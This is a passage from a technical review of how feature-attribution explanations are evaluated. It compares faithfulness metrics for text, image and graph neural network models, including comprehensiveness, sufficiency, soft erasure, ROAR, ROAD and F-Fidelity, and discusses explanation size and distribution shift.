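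Sufficiency changed more. When attention weights were used as attribution scores, the model with the worst sufficiency, 0.33, became second best at 0.25, and the model with the best, 0.09, dropped to joint fourth at 0.30.

On longer texts, the original and normalised rankings of models had a Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical orders) as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on AG-News and 0.43 for sufficiency on film reviews from SST-2. For rankings of attribution methods on the same model, the correlation never fell below 0.81.

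This stability is expected because, for one model and one input, normalisation subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same range, which cannot change the methods' order. It can change the order of their average scores, because it gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range. A researcher who compares methods on a single model can therefore usually skip the extra computation.

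Some differences between models remained. On longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that the methods' simplifying assumptions, such as that features act independently, fit the RoBERTa model less well.

A normalised score of 1 is the best attainable on one test, and a single ranking may not be able to reach it on both. In the "or" model, every ranking with the best comprehensiveness puts x₁ and x₂ before x₃ and x₄. Such a ranking has a sufficiency of 0.40, while the best attainable is 0.325. Even an ideal method would therefore appear imperfect on one of the tests.

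### Tests that use the size of the scores

All the measures so far use only the order of the features. Zhao and Aletras (2023) object in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* that this treats every word in an explanation as equally important.

Their alternative, soft erasure, removes part of each word. A language model represents a word as a list of numbers. In the soft removal test, each number in the list for a word with score a becomes zero with probability a, so a score of 0.7 erases about 70% of the list. In the soft keep test, each number is kept with probability a. The experimenter no longer has to choose explanation sizes, and partly erased words may also be closer to the training data than missing ones.

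Zhao and Aletras tested how often each measure scored a real explanation above a random one, using five attribution methods and four datasets. The soft removal test did so in 52.9% of cases, compared with 39.4% for the ordinary version, and the soft keep test in 46.2%, compared with 34.9%. These are clear improvements, but choosing at random would favor the real explanation 50% of the time. Ties may account for some of the low figures, because the measures set negative changes to zero and a tie does not count in the real explanation's favor.

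More seriously, soft erasure brings back differences in explanation size. On average, it removes a share of the input equal to the average score, which is 18% for method A and 56% for method B in the ten-feature example. Because the model is additive, the expected drop in output is the sum of each feature's contribution multiplied by its score, which is 0.51 for A and 0.88 for B. B looks much better, although the two rankings are identical and A's scores are closer to proportional to the contributions. A method that gives every word a score of 1 would get a perfect result on both soft tests.

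Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, use the scores without changing how many features the test removes. They run an ordinary insertion test and rescale the output to run from 0 to 1. At each step k they also compute the share of the total attribution that belongs to the features restored so far. The score is then

average over k of [output at k − |output at k − share of attribution at k|]

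The deletion metric adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, because low values are good. If the attribution scores are proportional to the changes in output, the two curves coincide and the penalty is zero.

Walker and colleagues' main example is a photograph of a warplane. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.992 on ordinary insertion, and guided backpropagation, which produces a sharper map, scored 0.975. Subtracting penalties of 0.183 and 0.067 gave final scores of 0.809 and 0.908, which reversed the order. They regard this as a correction because the Integrated Gradients map is noisier. Their judgement rests partly on how the maps look, but a sharper map is not necessarily closer to what the model used.

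They also report that the new measure ranks methods more consistently from image to image. On ImageNet with one network, agreement rose from 0.657 to 0.715, on a scale where 1 means the same order for every image. But consistency does not establish accuracy, since a measure that always favoured the sharpest map would be perfectly consistent.

On the ten features, the penalised insertion score is 0.80 for A and 0.73 for B, but soft erasure put B far ahead of A. A and B rank the features identically, yet the two measures, which both take account of the size of the attribution scores, disagree about which is better.

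### How much the missing scale matters

One reply to the objection about discarded magnitudes is that attribution scores have no common scale, so a test that depends on magnitudes may reward a convenient rescaling. This is a strong argument against using soft erasure to compare methods, because converting scores into erasure probabilities requires a fixed zero and a fixed unit. For example, halving all the scores halves the expected amount of erasure.

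The argument is weaker against magnitude alignment. Doubling all the scores leaves each score's share of the total unchanged, and Walker and colleagues argue that it should, because the ratio between any two scores stays the same. Adding a constant changes the ratios, so it changes the result of their measure but not the results of the ordinary tests. The measure needs a meaningful zero but no particular unit. Min-max scaling moves the zero, so an experimenter should compute the shares from the original scores.

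Even with a meaningful zero, the penalty can be wrong when features interact. For example, the dog detector needs only one of the two dogs. Equal scores for the dogs seem right, and their Shapley values would be equal. But restoring one dog raises the output from 0 to 1 and accounts for only half of the total attribution, so the method gets a penalty of 0.5 at that step. Giving all the attribution to one dog would avoid the penalty on the insertion test.

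Whether an evaluation should count the magnitudes of a method's scores depends on what those scores are defined to mean. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values divide a known total among the features, so an evaluation can fairly check how well they divide it. Grad-CAM has no fixed total, and many users want only the most important regions. It makes sense to compare all methods by their rankings at equal explanation size, and to test proportionality separately for the methods whose scores have a defined meaning. If one number combines both tests, readers can't tell whether a method scored poorly because of its ranking or its magnitudes.

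### Methods that optimise the curve

Tests that use only the ranking are also easy to optimise. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) shows that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are each a sum with one term for every top-k subset, so a beam search can look for the ranking with the best score directly, without an attribution method. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) similarly search for explanations that do well on average when they contain 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words.

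The greedy search in *Where Not to Learn* optimises a similar sum for image regions. For image classifiers, the quality of a subset S is

F(S) = p(S) + 1 − p(rest)

where p(S) is the probability of the class when only S is visible, and p(rest) is its probability when only the other regions are visible. Averaging p(S) over all the subsets gives the insertion score, and averaging p(rest) gives the deletion score. The average of F is therefore

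insertion score + 1 − deletion score

apart from small differences at the ends of the curves, and provided that both tests fill the hidden regions with black. The search maximises the same quantity that a benchmark based on insertion and deletion would measure.

*Where Not to Learn* uses this kind of ranking partly because earlier versions had done well on insertion and deletion. As with the optimised masks for the brain scans, such results mainly confirm that the search works. The paper also uses the rankings to train classifiers to rely on the right regions, and it checks those classifiers with RISE and gradient-based maps, neither of which was used in the training.

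Most researchers treat the curve as an indicator of what the model uses on the original input. Where the two differ, a search for the best curve can produce an explanation that scores well but misrepresents what the model uses. This would not be a problem if a good explanation were defined as one with a good curve, because optimising the curve would then be the best way to produce explanations. Cai and colleagues cite 2024 work by Wang and Wang in which optimised sequences of removals changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer reflected how the model behaves. The oval patch in the balloon example shows how this could happen, since a search for the highest balloon probability would favour restoring an oval.

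*Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* trains the model itself to score better on insertion and deletion. An improvement may then come from the model rather than the explanation, so comparing its scores with those of a model without this training is unreliable for the reasons Edin and colleagues give.

A fairer test of an optimised ranking would use a score the search did not optimise. For example, an experimenter could search with black pixels as the replacement, then measure the curve with blurred or random ones. If the ranking's lead over ordinary methods disappears, it probably came from the model's response to black pixels. The experimenter should also report how many times each method ran the model, because a search that uses 50,000 runs has many more chances to find a good order than a gradient method that uses one.

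## Graph explanations compared at equal sparsity

A graph neural network (GNN) takes as input a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the chemical bonds are the edges. Each atom starts with a list of numbers that records its element. Each layer updates every atom's list using its neighbours' lists, so after three layers the list contains information from up to three bonds away. The network then combines the lists and outputs, for example, the probability that the molecule causes mutations in bacteria. An explanation selects the atoms, bonds or paths of information through the layers that matter most to this output. For a mutagenic molecule, a chemist might expect the explanation to include a nitro group (a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygen atoms).

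### Two fidelity scores and sparsity

Gui, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *FlowX*, give the usual measures. Let p be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full graph G, and let S be the explanation. Then

Fidelity+ = p(G) − p(G without S)

Fidelity− = p(G) − p(S alone)

Sparsity = 1 − |S|/d

where d is the number of nodes or edges. All three are averages over the test graphs. Fidelity+ is the removal test, and a high value is good. Fidelity− is the keep test, and a low value is good.

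Fidelity− is the sufficiency gap without the absolute value, so it can be negative. In *GStarX*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) show a molecule for which their method selected only the oxygen atoms of the nitro groups. Fidelity− was −0.234 for this selection and −0.143 for the parts that chemists consider mutagenic. Zhang and colleagues treat lower values as better, which favors their method's selection. Both selections made the model more confident than the whole molecule did, but the output for the chemists' selection was closer to the original, so the sufficiency gap would rank that selection first.

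As sparsity rises, explanations get smaller, so Fidelity+ tends to fall and Fidelity− tends to rise. Gui and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison needs similar sparsity levels. They plotted both scores against sparsity for their own methods and ten others on nine datasets. The version of FlowX trained for the keep test beat most methods on nearly every dataset. The exception was Graph-SST2, a set of film-review sentences converted into graphs, where RC-Explainer did better. Gui and colleagues suggest that one or two keywords are enough for these predictions, and that RC-Explainer searches small explanations thoroughly because it builds them from nothing. RC-Explainer did worse on datasets that need large explanations.

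### Atoms, bonds and paths

Equal sparsity also requires a common unit. Gui and colleagues convert all scores to edge scores. An edge gets the sum of the scores of all paths through it, or the average score of the two nodes it connects. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) convert edges to nodes by selecting every node that touches an important edge.

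Converting an explanation from edges to nodes can change its sparsity. The 188 molecules in MUTAG, a standard dataset, have about 18 atoms (nodes) and 20 bonds (edges) on average. An explanation containing four of 20 bonds has a sparsity of 0.80. If the four bonds form a chain, they touch five atoms, and the sparsity in atoms is 0.72. If no two bonds share an atom, they touch eight atoms, and the sparsity in atoms is 0.56. Comparisons should therefore match sparsity after the conversion.

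Converting the units still leaves the methods with different subsets to choose from. For example, a method that selects bonds cannot pick the two oxygen atoms of a nitro group without also picking the nitrogen between them.

### Explainers that return a finished subset

Many explainers score every edge. GNNExplainer, for example, adjusts a mask over the edges for each graph, and PGExplainer trains a separate network to predict the mask. SubgraphX, which Yuan and colleagues introduced, instead returns a single connected subgraph. It starts from the whole graph and removes nodes one at a time, keeping only the largest connected part if the graph splits. A tree search tries many sequences of removals, each ending when the remaining subgraph is within a size limit. The method estimates a Shapley value for each subgraph, treating it as a single player, and returns the final subgraph with the highest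 value.

SubgraphX doesn't score individual atoms, so there is nothing to threshold. Users can take larger subgraphs from earlier in the search, but the best five-atom subgraph need not lie inside the best ten-atom subgraph. Each point on a SubgraphX curve is therefore a separate explanation. This can be an advantage, because an explanation built from a ranking must keep the top-ranked atoms at every larger size. A disadvantage is that the subgraph must be connected, so SubgraphX could cover only one nitro group on the molecule discussed above.

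PGM-Explainer also returns a finished subset. It randomly alters node features, records the effect on the prediction, and fits a statistical model of which nodes the prediction depends on. Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues (2024) note in *On GNN explanability with activation rules* that PGM-Explainer's explanations do not take edges into account.

A finished subset is a single point on a plot of fidelity against sparsity. *GDLNN* (2025) plots its own method and SubgraphX as lines, and PL4XGL as dots. A dot's position above or below a line shows which method is better only at that dot's sparsity. The most exact comparison is between the subset and the same number of top-ranked nodes from the other method, as with the optimised masks for the brain scans.

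The result can be clear even when the explanations differ in size. In *BAGEL*, Rathee, Anand and colleagues (2022) took papers that a model had misclassified in the Cora citation network. They linked each one to ten training papers with its correct label and retrained the model. If the retrained model classified the paper correctly, a good explanation should include those ten papers.

With one network design, GAT, GNNExplainer found more of the decoys with fewer nodes (88% using 20) than the method from the *Zorro* paper (83% using 40). With another design, APPNP, Zorro found 79% using 38 nodes and GNNExplainer found 67% using 20. The APPNP result does not show which method ranks nodes better, because GNNExplainer might have found more decoys with 18 more nodes.

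Precision, the share of selected nodes that are decoys, would be misleading here because its maximum depends on how many nodes are selected. With ten decoys, it can reach 0.50 for 20 selected nodes but only 0.25 for 40.

### What "similar sparsity" can hide

Yuan and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both acknowledge that they could not control sparsity exactly. One reason is rounding, which matters most in small graphs. GStarX multiplies the number of nodes by the share to keep and rounds down. For a ten-word sentence, the eight sparsity levels from 0.50 to 0.85 therefore give only five different explanation sizes. At the 0.85 level, GStarX keeps one word, so the true sparsity is 0.90, while a method that rounded up would keep two words.

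A shared size limit controls explanation size even less strictly. In one test on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each, Yuan and colleagues limited SubgraphX's explanations to fewer than 15 atoms. Explanations of 5 and 14 atoms would both satisfy that limit.

A mismatch in sparsity matters more where the curve is steeper. In the ten-feature example, going from one feature to two reduces the gap by 0.20, but going from eight to nine reduces it by only 0.01. Mismatches therefore matter most for small explanations. Plotting the sparsity reached, instead of the target, would let readers see whether a lead is larger than the effect of one extra node.

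### The uniform mask

Some tests use the scores directly as a soft mask. In one of BAGEL's tests, each feature keeps a share of its value equal to its score, and random noise replaces the rest. Fidelity is the share of noisy copies for which the prediction stays the same.

Rathee and colleagues warn that a uniform mask can do well on such a test, as it can with soft erasure, because it can amount to using the complete input. They therefore also report the entropy of the scores, after dividing each score by the total:

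H = −sum of pᵢ log pᵢ

If k nodes have equal scores and the rest have zero, the entropy H is log k, so a lower value means a more concentrated explanation. On PubMed, another citation network, Zorro and PGM-Explainer both had a fidelity of 0.96 with APPNP. Their entropies were 1.25 and 2.93, equivalent to about 3.5 and 19 equally weighted nodes.

However, entropy does not measure how much of the input remains. A mask with a score of 0.1 everywhere has the same entropy as one with a score of 1 everywhere, but the first replaces 90% of the input with noise. The average score would distinguish them. *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026) reports this average as "soft sparsity", so a higher value means a less sparse explanation. In one case, the fidelity score was an excellent 0.37% (lower is better), but the average edge score was 88.66%, so the explanation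 still contained many edges.

Turning soft masks into subsets helps only if the cut-off is sensible. For film reviews, Rathee and colleagues kept every word that scored above the mean and compared these words with passages that people had marked, which averaged 165 words. GNNExplainer kept 168 words for one network and 410 for another. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.54 for the first and 0.35 for the second. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off, was almost the same for both, at 0.46 and 0.45, so most of the difference in F1 probably came from the number of words kept.

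### GStarX's size-weighted score

Zhang and colleagues combine both fidelity scores and size in one number, harmonic fidelity. With r = |S|/d, they compute

m₁ = Fidelity+ × (1 − r)

m₂ = Fidelity− × r

They rescale m₁ and m₂ to a = (1 + m₁)/2 and b = (1 − m₂)/2, so that higher is better for both, and take the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b).

Applied to the correct ranking in the ten-feature example, the formula gives these scores:

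| Features kept | Fidelity+ | Fidelity− | Harmonic fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.579 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.557 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |

The formula gives almost the same score to a one-feature subset that reproduces 40% of the output and a seven-feature subset that reproduces 97%, regardless of what the explanation is for. But someone who wants only the main reason for a prediction would prefer the smaller subset, while someone checking a molecule for every toxic group would prefer the larger one.

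The formula also trades Fidelity+ against explanation size unevenly. To keep m₁ the same, Fidelity+ has to rise by 12.5% when the explanation grows from 10% of the graph to 20%, but it has to double when the explanation grows from 80% to 90%. The formula barely penalizes small explanations for failing the keep test. It reduces the one-feature subset's Fidelity− from 0.60 to 0.06, and an empty explanation gets no penalty even though it fails the test completely.

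### Six methods on six datasets

Zhang and colleagues used this score to compare six methods on graph convolutional networks, a common type of GNN. BA2Motifs contains artificial graphs with either a house shape or a ring attached. BACE, BBBP and MUTAG contain molecules, and GraphSST2 and Twitter contain sentences. They ran each method at sparsity levels from 0.50 to 0.85, in steps of 0.05. The table gives each method's best harmonic fidelity.

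| Dataset (test graphs) | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer | SubgraphX | GraphSVX | OrphicX | GStarX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2Motifs (100) | 0.484 | 0.488 | 0.605 | 0.502 | 0.509 | 0.582 |
| BACE (152) | 0.502 | 0.513 | 0.552 | 0.507 | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| BBBP (200) | 0.474 | 0.475 | 0.561 | 0.535 | 0.489 | 0.523 |
| GraphSST2 (1,821) | 0.485 | 0.520 | 0.549 | 0.505 | 0.492 | 0.552 |
| MUTAG (20) | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.525 | 0.521 | 0.493 | 0.617 |
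| Twitter (692) | 0.484 | 0.494 | 0.549 | 0.499 | 0.494 | 0.572 |
| Average | 0.484 | 0.493 | 0.557 | 0.511 | 0.495 | 0.573 |

GStarX came first on four datasets and SubgraphX on the other two. Fifteen of the 36 results are below 0.500, the score of an empty explanation, even though each is the best of eight. By this measure, the methods did worse in those 15 cases than selecting nothing, but a table without that baseline would make them look only mediocre.

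GStarX's higher average depends almost entirely on MUTAG, which has only 20 test molecules. Without MUTAG, the averages are 0.564 for GStarX and 0.563 for SubgraphX. Reporting the best of eight results also means the scores are no longer matched by size, because one method's best score may come at a sparsity of 0.50 and another's at 0.85. Zhang and colleagues also plot fidelity against sparsity, and these plots are better for comparing methods at equal size.

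### How newer studies handle size

Many recent papers still plot curves at matched sparsity. *FSX* (2026) does so for both fidelity scores, and its method's lead on Fidelity+ is clearest on artificial graphs at sparsities above 0.8. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) reports results at six levels from 0.50 to 0.75. Its method, GraphOracle, has the best Fidelity+ on all six datasets, but on BA-2Motifs the competing method PGIB has a better Fidelity− at the higher sparsity levels, a change that a single average across levels would hide.

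*Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) averages Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− over sparsity levels. It also measures how far the result at each level is from the average, and treats a small difference as a sign of stability. But for any method, Fidelity+ minus Fidelity− changes from −Δ for an empty explanation to +Δ for a complete one, where Δ is the difference between the original and baseline outputs. How stable a method looks therefore depends partly on the range of sizes tested.

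Other studies still include explanation size in the score. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (2025) removes everything that scores above 0.01 and multiplies the share of predictions that change by the average sparsity. Multiplying two averages can give a useless method a positive score. If a method removes all of one graph, which changes the prediction, and none of another, which doesn't, both averages are 0.5 and their product is 0.25, although the product for each graph is zero.

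In their 2026 benchmark, Nerini and colleagues count the removals needed to change a prediction, and they don't combine their measures into a single score. They compared eight explainers on ten tasks, using about two million explanations, and looked for explainers that no other method beat on one measure without doing worse on another. Some explainers met this standard consistently, but none was best overall. This approach doesn't require fixed weights for size and fidelity, but it can leave several methods unranked.

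Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, leave out sparsity, which ten of the 19 earlier papers and frameworks in their overview measure. They argue that using it puts brevity ahead of faithfulness and may favour explanations that omit critical features. This is a good reason not to reward explanations for being small, but comparisons between methods should still account for size, because a cut-off that keeps more of the graph makes the keep test easier.

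Even when explanations are the same size, testing them can give the model graphs unlike those it was trained on. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) compares methods at matched sparsity. It keeps the edges and replaces node features with values shuffled from elsewhere in the same graph, but cautions that the altered graphs may still affect the scores. A variant called Robust Fidelity is meant to reduce this problem. When a test deletes nodes instead, removing explanations of equal size can damage the graph by very different amounts. For example, removing three atoms from the end of a chain leaves one piece, while removing three non-adjacent atoms from its interior leaves four.

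## Do the curves rank methods correctly? Tests with deliberately damaged explanations

As an experimenter replaces more of an input, the input looks less like the model's training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. This problem, called distribution shift, can distort any size curve, even when the explanations being compared are the same size.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 network's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks of the same design, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still held most of the information about their class, and the first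 network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

Much smaller changes can also lower accuracy sharply. Zheng and colleagues tested a ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in 100 classes. Setting a random 5% of the pixels to zero lowered its accuracy from 73.23% to 56.70%, and 10% lowered it to 41.81%. On this network, a removal test would make even randomly ranked pixels look important. Gevaert and colleagues stop deleting at 15% of the pixels to limit distribution shift, but that is still too many for a network this fragile.

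### Retraining at every size

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each attribution method, the experimenter computes explanations for all the training and test images and replaces the 10% of pixels ranked most important with the average colour. The experimenter then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images, measures its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeats the process for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A good method should make accuracy fall quickly. Testing 18 methods on three image collections at five sizes, with five training runs for each combination, meant training 1,350 networks.

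Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which combine the gradients of several noisy copies of an image, did far better.

The main objection to ROAR is that it tests a different model from the one the attribution method explained. A retrained network can learn to use other parts of the image. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison for this reason. They argued that it measures which features are informative in the data, whereas attribution methods are supposed to show which features a particular model uses.

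Hooker and colleagues compared the test with and without retraining on artificial data with 16 features. Four of the features carry the signal, and all 16 share a common source of noise. They fitted a linear model and then removed the 12 signal-free features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until the signal features began to be removed. They conclude that the test without retraining wrongly gives a bad ranking a good score. But a linear model fitted to such data generally gives weight to the 12 features, because they help cancel the noise in the other four. The original model depends on them, so the quick fall in accuracy is partly a correct result about that model.

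ROAR also copes poorly with redundant features, because accuracy may not fall until the last of them is gone, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge.

### Information in the shape of the mask

Another problem with retraining is that the network can learn from where pixels were removed. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a simple task, in which a network must classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method marks the object, and the experimenter paints over it. The retrained network can now classify the picture correctly from the position of the paint, so accuracy stays high and the good method gets a bad score.

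They describe the leak with an identity from information theory:

class information in the altered image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the mask − correction

The first term on the right is the information the pixels add once the mask is known. The correction is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If the removed pixels are always filled with the same colour, the altered image reveals the mask, so the correction is almost zero and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

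The leak can be large. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes), without any pixel values. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for the full pictures.

A leak raises the retrained network's accuracy whichever pixels the experimenter removes. This hurts a method when its top-ranked pixels are removed first and helps it when its bottom-ranked pixels are removed first. The same version of Integrated Gradients came last of four in the test that removed top-ranked pixels first, and came first in the other test. Across eight methods, the rankings from the two tests had a correlation of −0.01.

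Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides the mask better. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) plus a little random noise. Where neighbouring pixels are missing too, it solves for all of them together. The correlation between the two tests rose to 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without it. Since retraining now made little difference to the rankings, ROAD skips it, which cut the time for evaluating one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

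ROAD still depends on the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph, neither of which used a model to choose the pixels. After retraining, accuracy was 71% after removing random single pixels and 28% after removing one random rectangle. Scattered pixels are much easier to guess from their surroundings than a whole missing head.

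They then blurred the maps from several attribution methods. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it cannot add information about what the model does. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) similarly reports that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results level with Grad-CAM's. A method may therefore score better on these tests because its maps are smoother, even though every method removes the same number of pixels.

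### Removing only part of the explanation

Another approach is to keep the same model and remove less of the graph. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* that the two bonds that explain why a molecule is mutagenic would never occur alone in the training data. Their measure, Robust Fidelity, therefore removes only a random tenth of the explanation's edges in the removal test. In the keep test, it keeps the whole explanation and removes a random tenth of the other edges. It repeats both tests 50 times and averages the results.

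They checked the measure on graphs with known explanations, which they damaged by dropping true edges and adding false ones. In the removal test, the score should fall as the damage grows, so the rank correlation between the two should be −1. For mutagenic molecules and one network design, the correlation was −0.19 for ordinary Fidelity+ and −1.00 for the robust version. On one artificial dataset with another network design, both versions ranked the explanations in exactly the wrong order.

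Explanation size may account for some of the agreement. The researchers held the share of false edges constant when computing each correlation, so the more damaged explanations had lost more true edges and were smaller. Removing a tenth of a smaller explanation removes fewer edges and tends to change the output less, whatever those edges are. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't correct for size.

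### How F-Fidelity works

F-Fidelity, from the later paper by Zheng and colleagues, combines partial removal with a single round of extra training and compares explanations at fixed sizes. The experimenter further trains a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of the features, up to β, missing. Because these masks don't depend on any attribution method, they cannot leak information about the class, and the same copy can be used to test every method. For two methods on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the whole procedure took 4,026 seconds, compared with 7,378 for ROAR.

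In the evaluation, the experimenter never removes more features than the copy saw missing in training. Let d be the number of features, s the number in the explanation, and α the largest share of either part that the experimenter is willing to remove. The removal test deletes a random share α⁺ of the explanation, and the keep test deletes a random share α⁻ of everything else:

α⁺ = min(α, βd/s)

α⁻ = min(α, βd/(d − s))

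The score is the drop in accuracy, averaged over 50 random deletions. It should be high for the removal test and low for the keep test. With the default settings, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an input with 1,000 features gives these numbers:

| Features in explanation | Share of explanation removed | Features removed | Share of the rest removed | Features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 10.5% | 100 |
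| 200 | 50% | 100 | 12.5% | 100 |
| 500 | 20% | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| 800 | 12.5% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 950 | 10.5% | 100 | 50% | 25 |

With this change, explanations no longer score better in the removal test just for being larger. If an explanation contains the whole input, the test now removes a random tenth of it, which barely affects the retrained copy's accuracy. On CIFAR-100, that accuracy was 73.10% on intact pictures and 72.97% with 10% of the pixels missing. In the keep test, a complete explanation still gets a perfect score.

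As a result, the two tests no longer measure necessity and sufficiency. Deleting a random tenth of the region showing two dogs will probably leave both recognisable, so the removal test cannot show whether the classifier needs them. The keep test never gives the model the explanation alone. F-Fidelity can help rank methods at a given size, but users can't tell from it whether a subset of that size is enough.

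Some distribution shift also remains, because the training masks scatter the missing pixels over the whole picture while the evaluation concentrates them in the explanation. If the explanation covers a fifth of the picture, the evaluation removes half the pixels in that fifth. The copy is also a slightly different model from the original. A vision transformer's accuracy on intact CIFAR-100 pictures fell from 50.25% to 46.91% after the extra training, and in tests on a ResNet, larger values of β reduced the copy's agreement with the original.

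### Ranking maps with known amounts of noise

To test the measures, Zheng and colleagues started with maps from an established attribution method and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise. On the image collections, they made six versions of each method, with noise levels from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. Versions with less noise should always rank higher. They scored every version at 19 explanation sizes, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5, and correlated the scores with the noise level. The ideal correlation is −1 for the removal test, because noise should make the drop in accuracy smaller, and +1 for the keep test.

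They report one correlation based on the area under each version's whole curve and another that averages the correlations at each of the 19 sizes. The two can differ greatly. Suppose a clean map scores slightly worse than a noisy one at 15 sizes and much better at the other four. The clean map wins by area, which gives a correlation of −1, but the single-size correlations average +0.58. A researcher who tested only one size would usually rank the two maps wrongly.

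The table shows the removal results for ResNet image networks. In each cell, the first number is the correlation for the whole-curve areas and the second is the average over single sizes.

| Pictures and starting method | Plain fidelity | ROAR | Robust Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | +0.81 / +0.57 | +0.99 / +0.76 | +0.20 / +0.09 | −0.60 / −0.71 |
| CIFAR-100, LayerCAM | +0.77 / +0.53 | +0.98 / +0.81 | +0.26 / −0.02 | −0.26 / −0.50 |
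| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 / −0.36 | −0.66 / −0.54 | −1.00 / −1.00 | −1.00 / −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 / −0.42 | +0.63 / +0.54 | −1.00 / −0.99 | −1.00 / −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 / −0.38 | −0.83 / −0.50 | −1.00 / −0.99 | −1.00 / −1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain fidelity and ROAR rank the versions almost backwards. Of the four, only F-Fidelity gets the direction right, but −0.60 is still poor for such an easy task. With six versions, that score could mean, for example, that the clean map came fourth and the two noisiest maps were swapped. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, F-Fidelity scored only −0.26.

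Plain fidelity's reversal probably occurs because noise turns Grad-CAM's compact patch into dots spread over the picture. The original network performs poorly when scattered dots are missing, so the noisier map produces the bigger drop. ROAR's reversal is harder to explain. Song and colleagues' results with rectangles suggest that, after retraining, removing a compact patch should do more damage, which would favour the clean map. Zheng and colleagues attribute the reversal to leakage and possible problems with the retraining. Leakage would fit, since a clean patch reveals to the network where the object was and noise hides that.

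Most of the improvement over plain fidelity comes from partial removal. Robust Fidelity, which has no extra training, matches F-Fidelity almost exactly in three of the five rows. The extra training matters in the two rows where the other metrics fail.

The keep test was much easier on these images, where the whole-curve correlation was +1.00 for all four measures and all five rows. On sensor readings from a boiler, the removal test was easier. With one network design, every measure did well on removal, while the keep correlations were 0.22 for plain fidelity, 0.36 for ROAR, 0.53 for Robust Fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

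On text, plain fidelity was usually good enough. For a simple recurrent network tested on film reviews, it reached −1.00 on removal and +1.00 on keeping, both for whole curves and at single sizes, and neither robust version could improve on that. Deleting 10% of the words at random also lowered this network's accuracy only slightly, from 82.45% to 79.82%. Zheng and colleagues recommend first checking how much accuracy drops when 5% or 10% of the features are missing at random. Plain fidelity is enough if accuracy hardly changes, but F-Fidelity is safer if it drops sharply.

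### Can the curve reveal the right explanation size?

Because F-Fidelity's removal score doesn't keep rising with size, Zheng and colleagues suggest that the shape of its curve can show how large the explanation should be. Their theorem assumes that the features fall into groups of equal importance, that the chance of a correct prediction depends only on how many features remain in each group, and that adding one feature from a more important group outweighs adding any number from less important ones. It also requires the attribution method to rank the features by their true Shapley values, and the retrained copy to predict as well as the data allow when up to βd features are missing.

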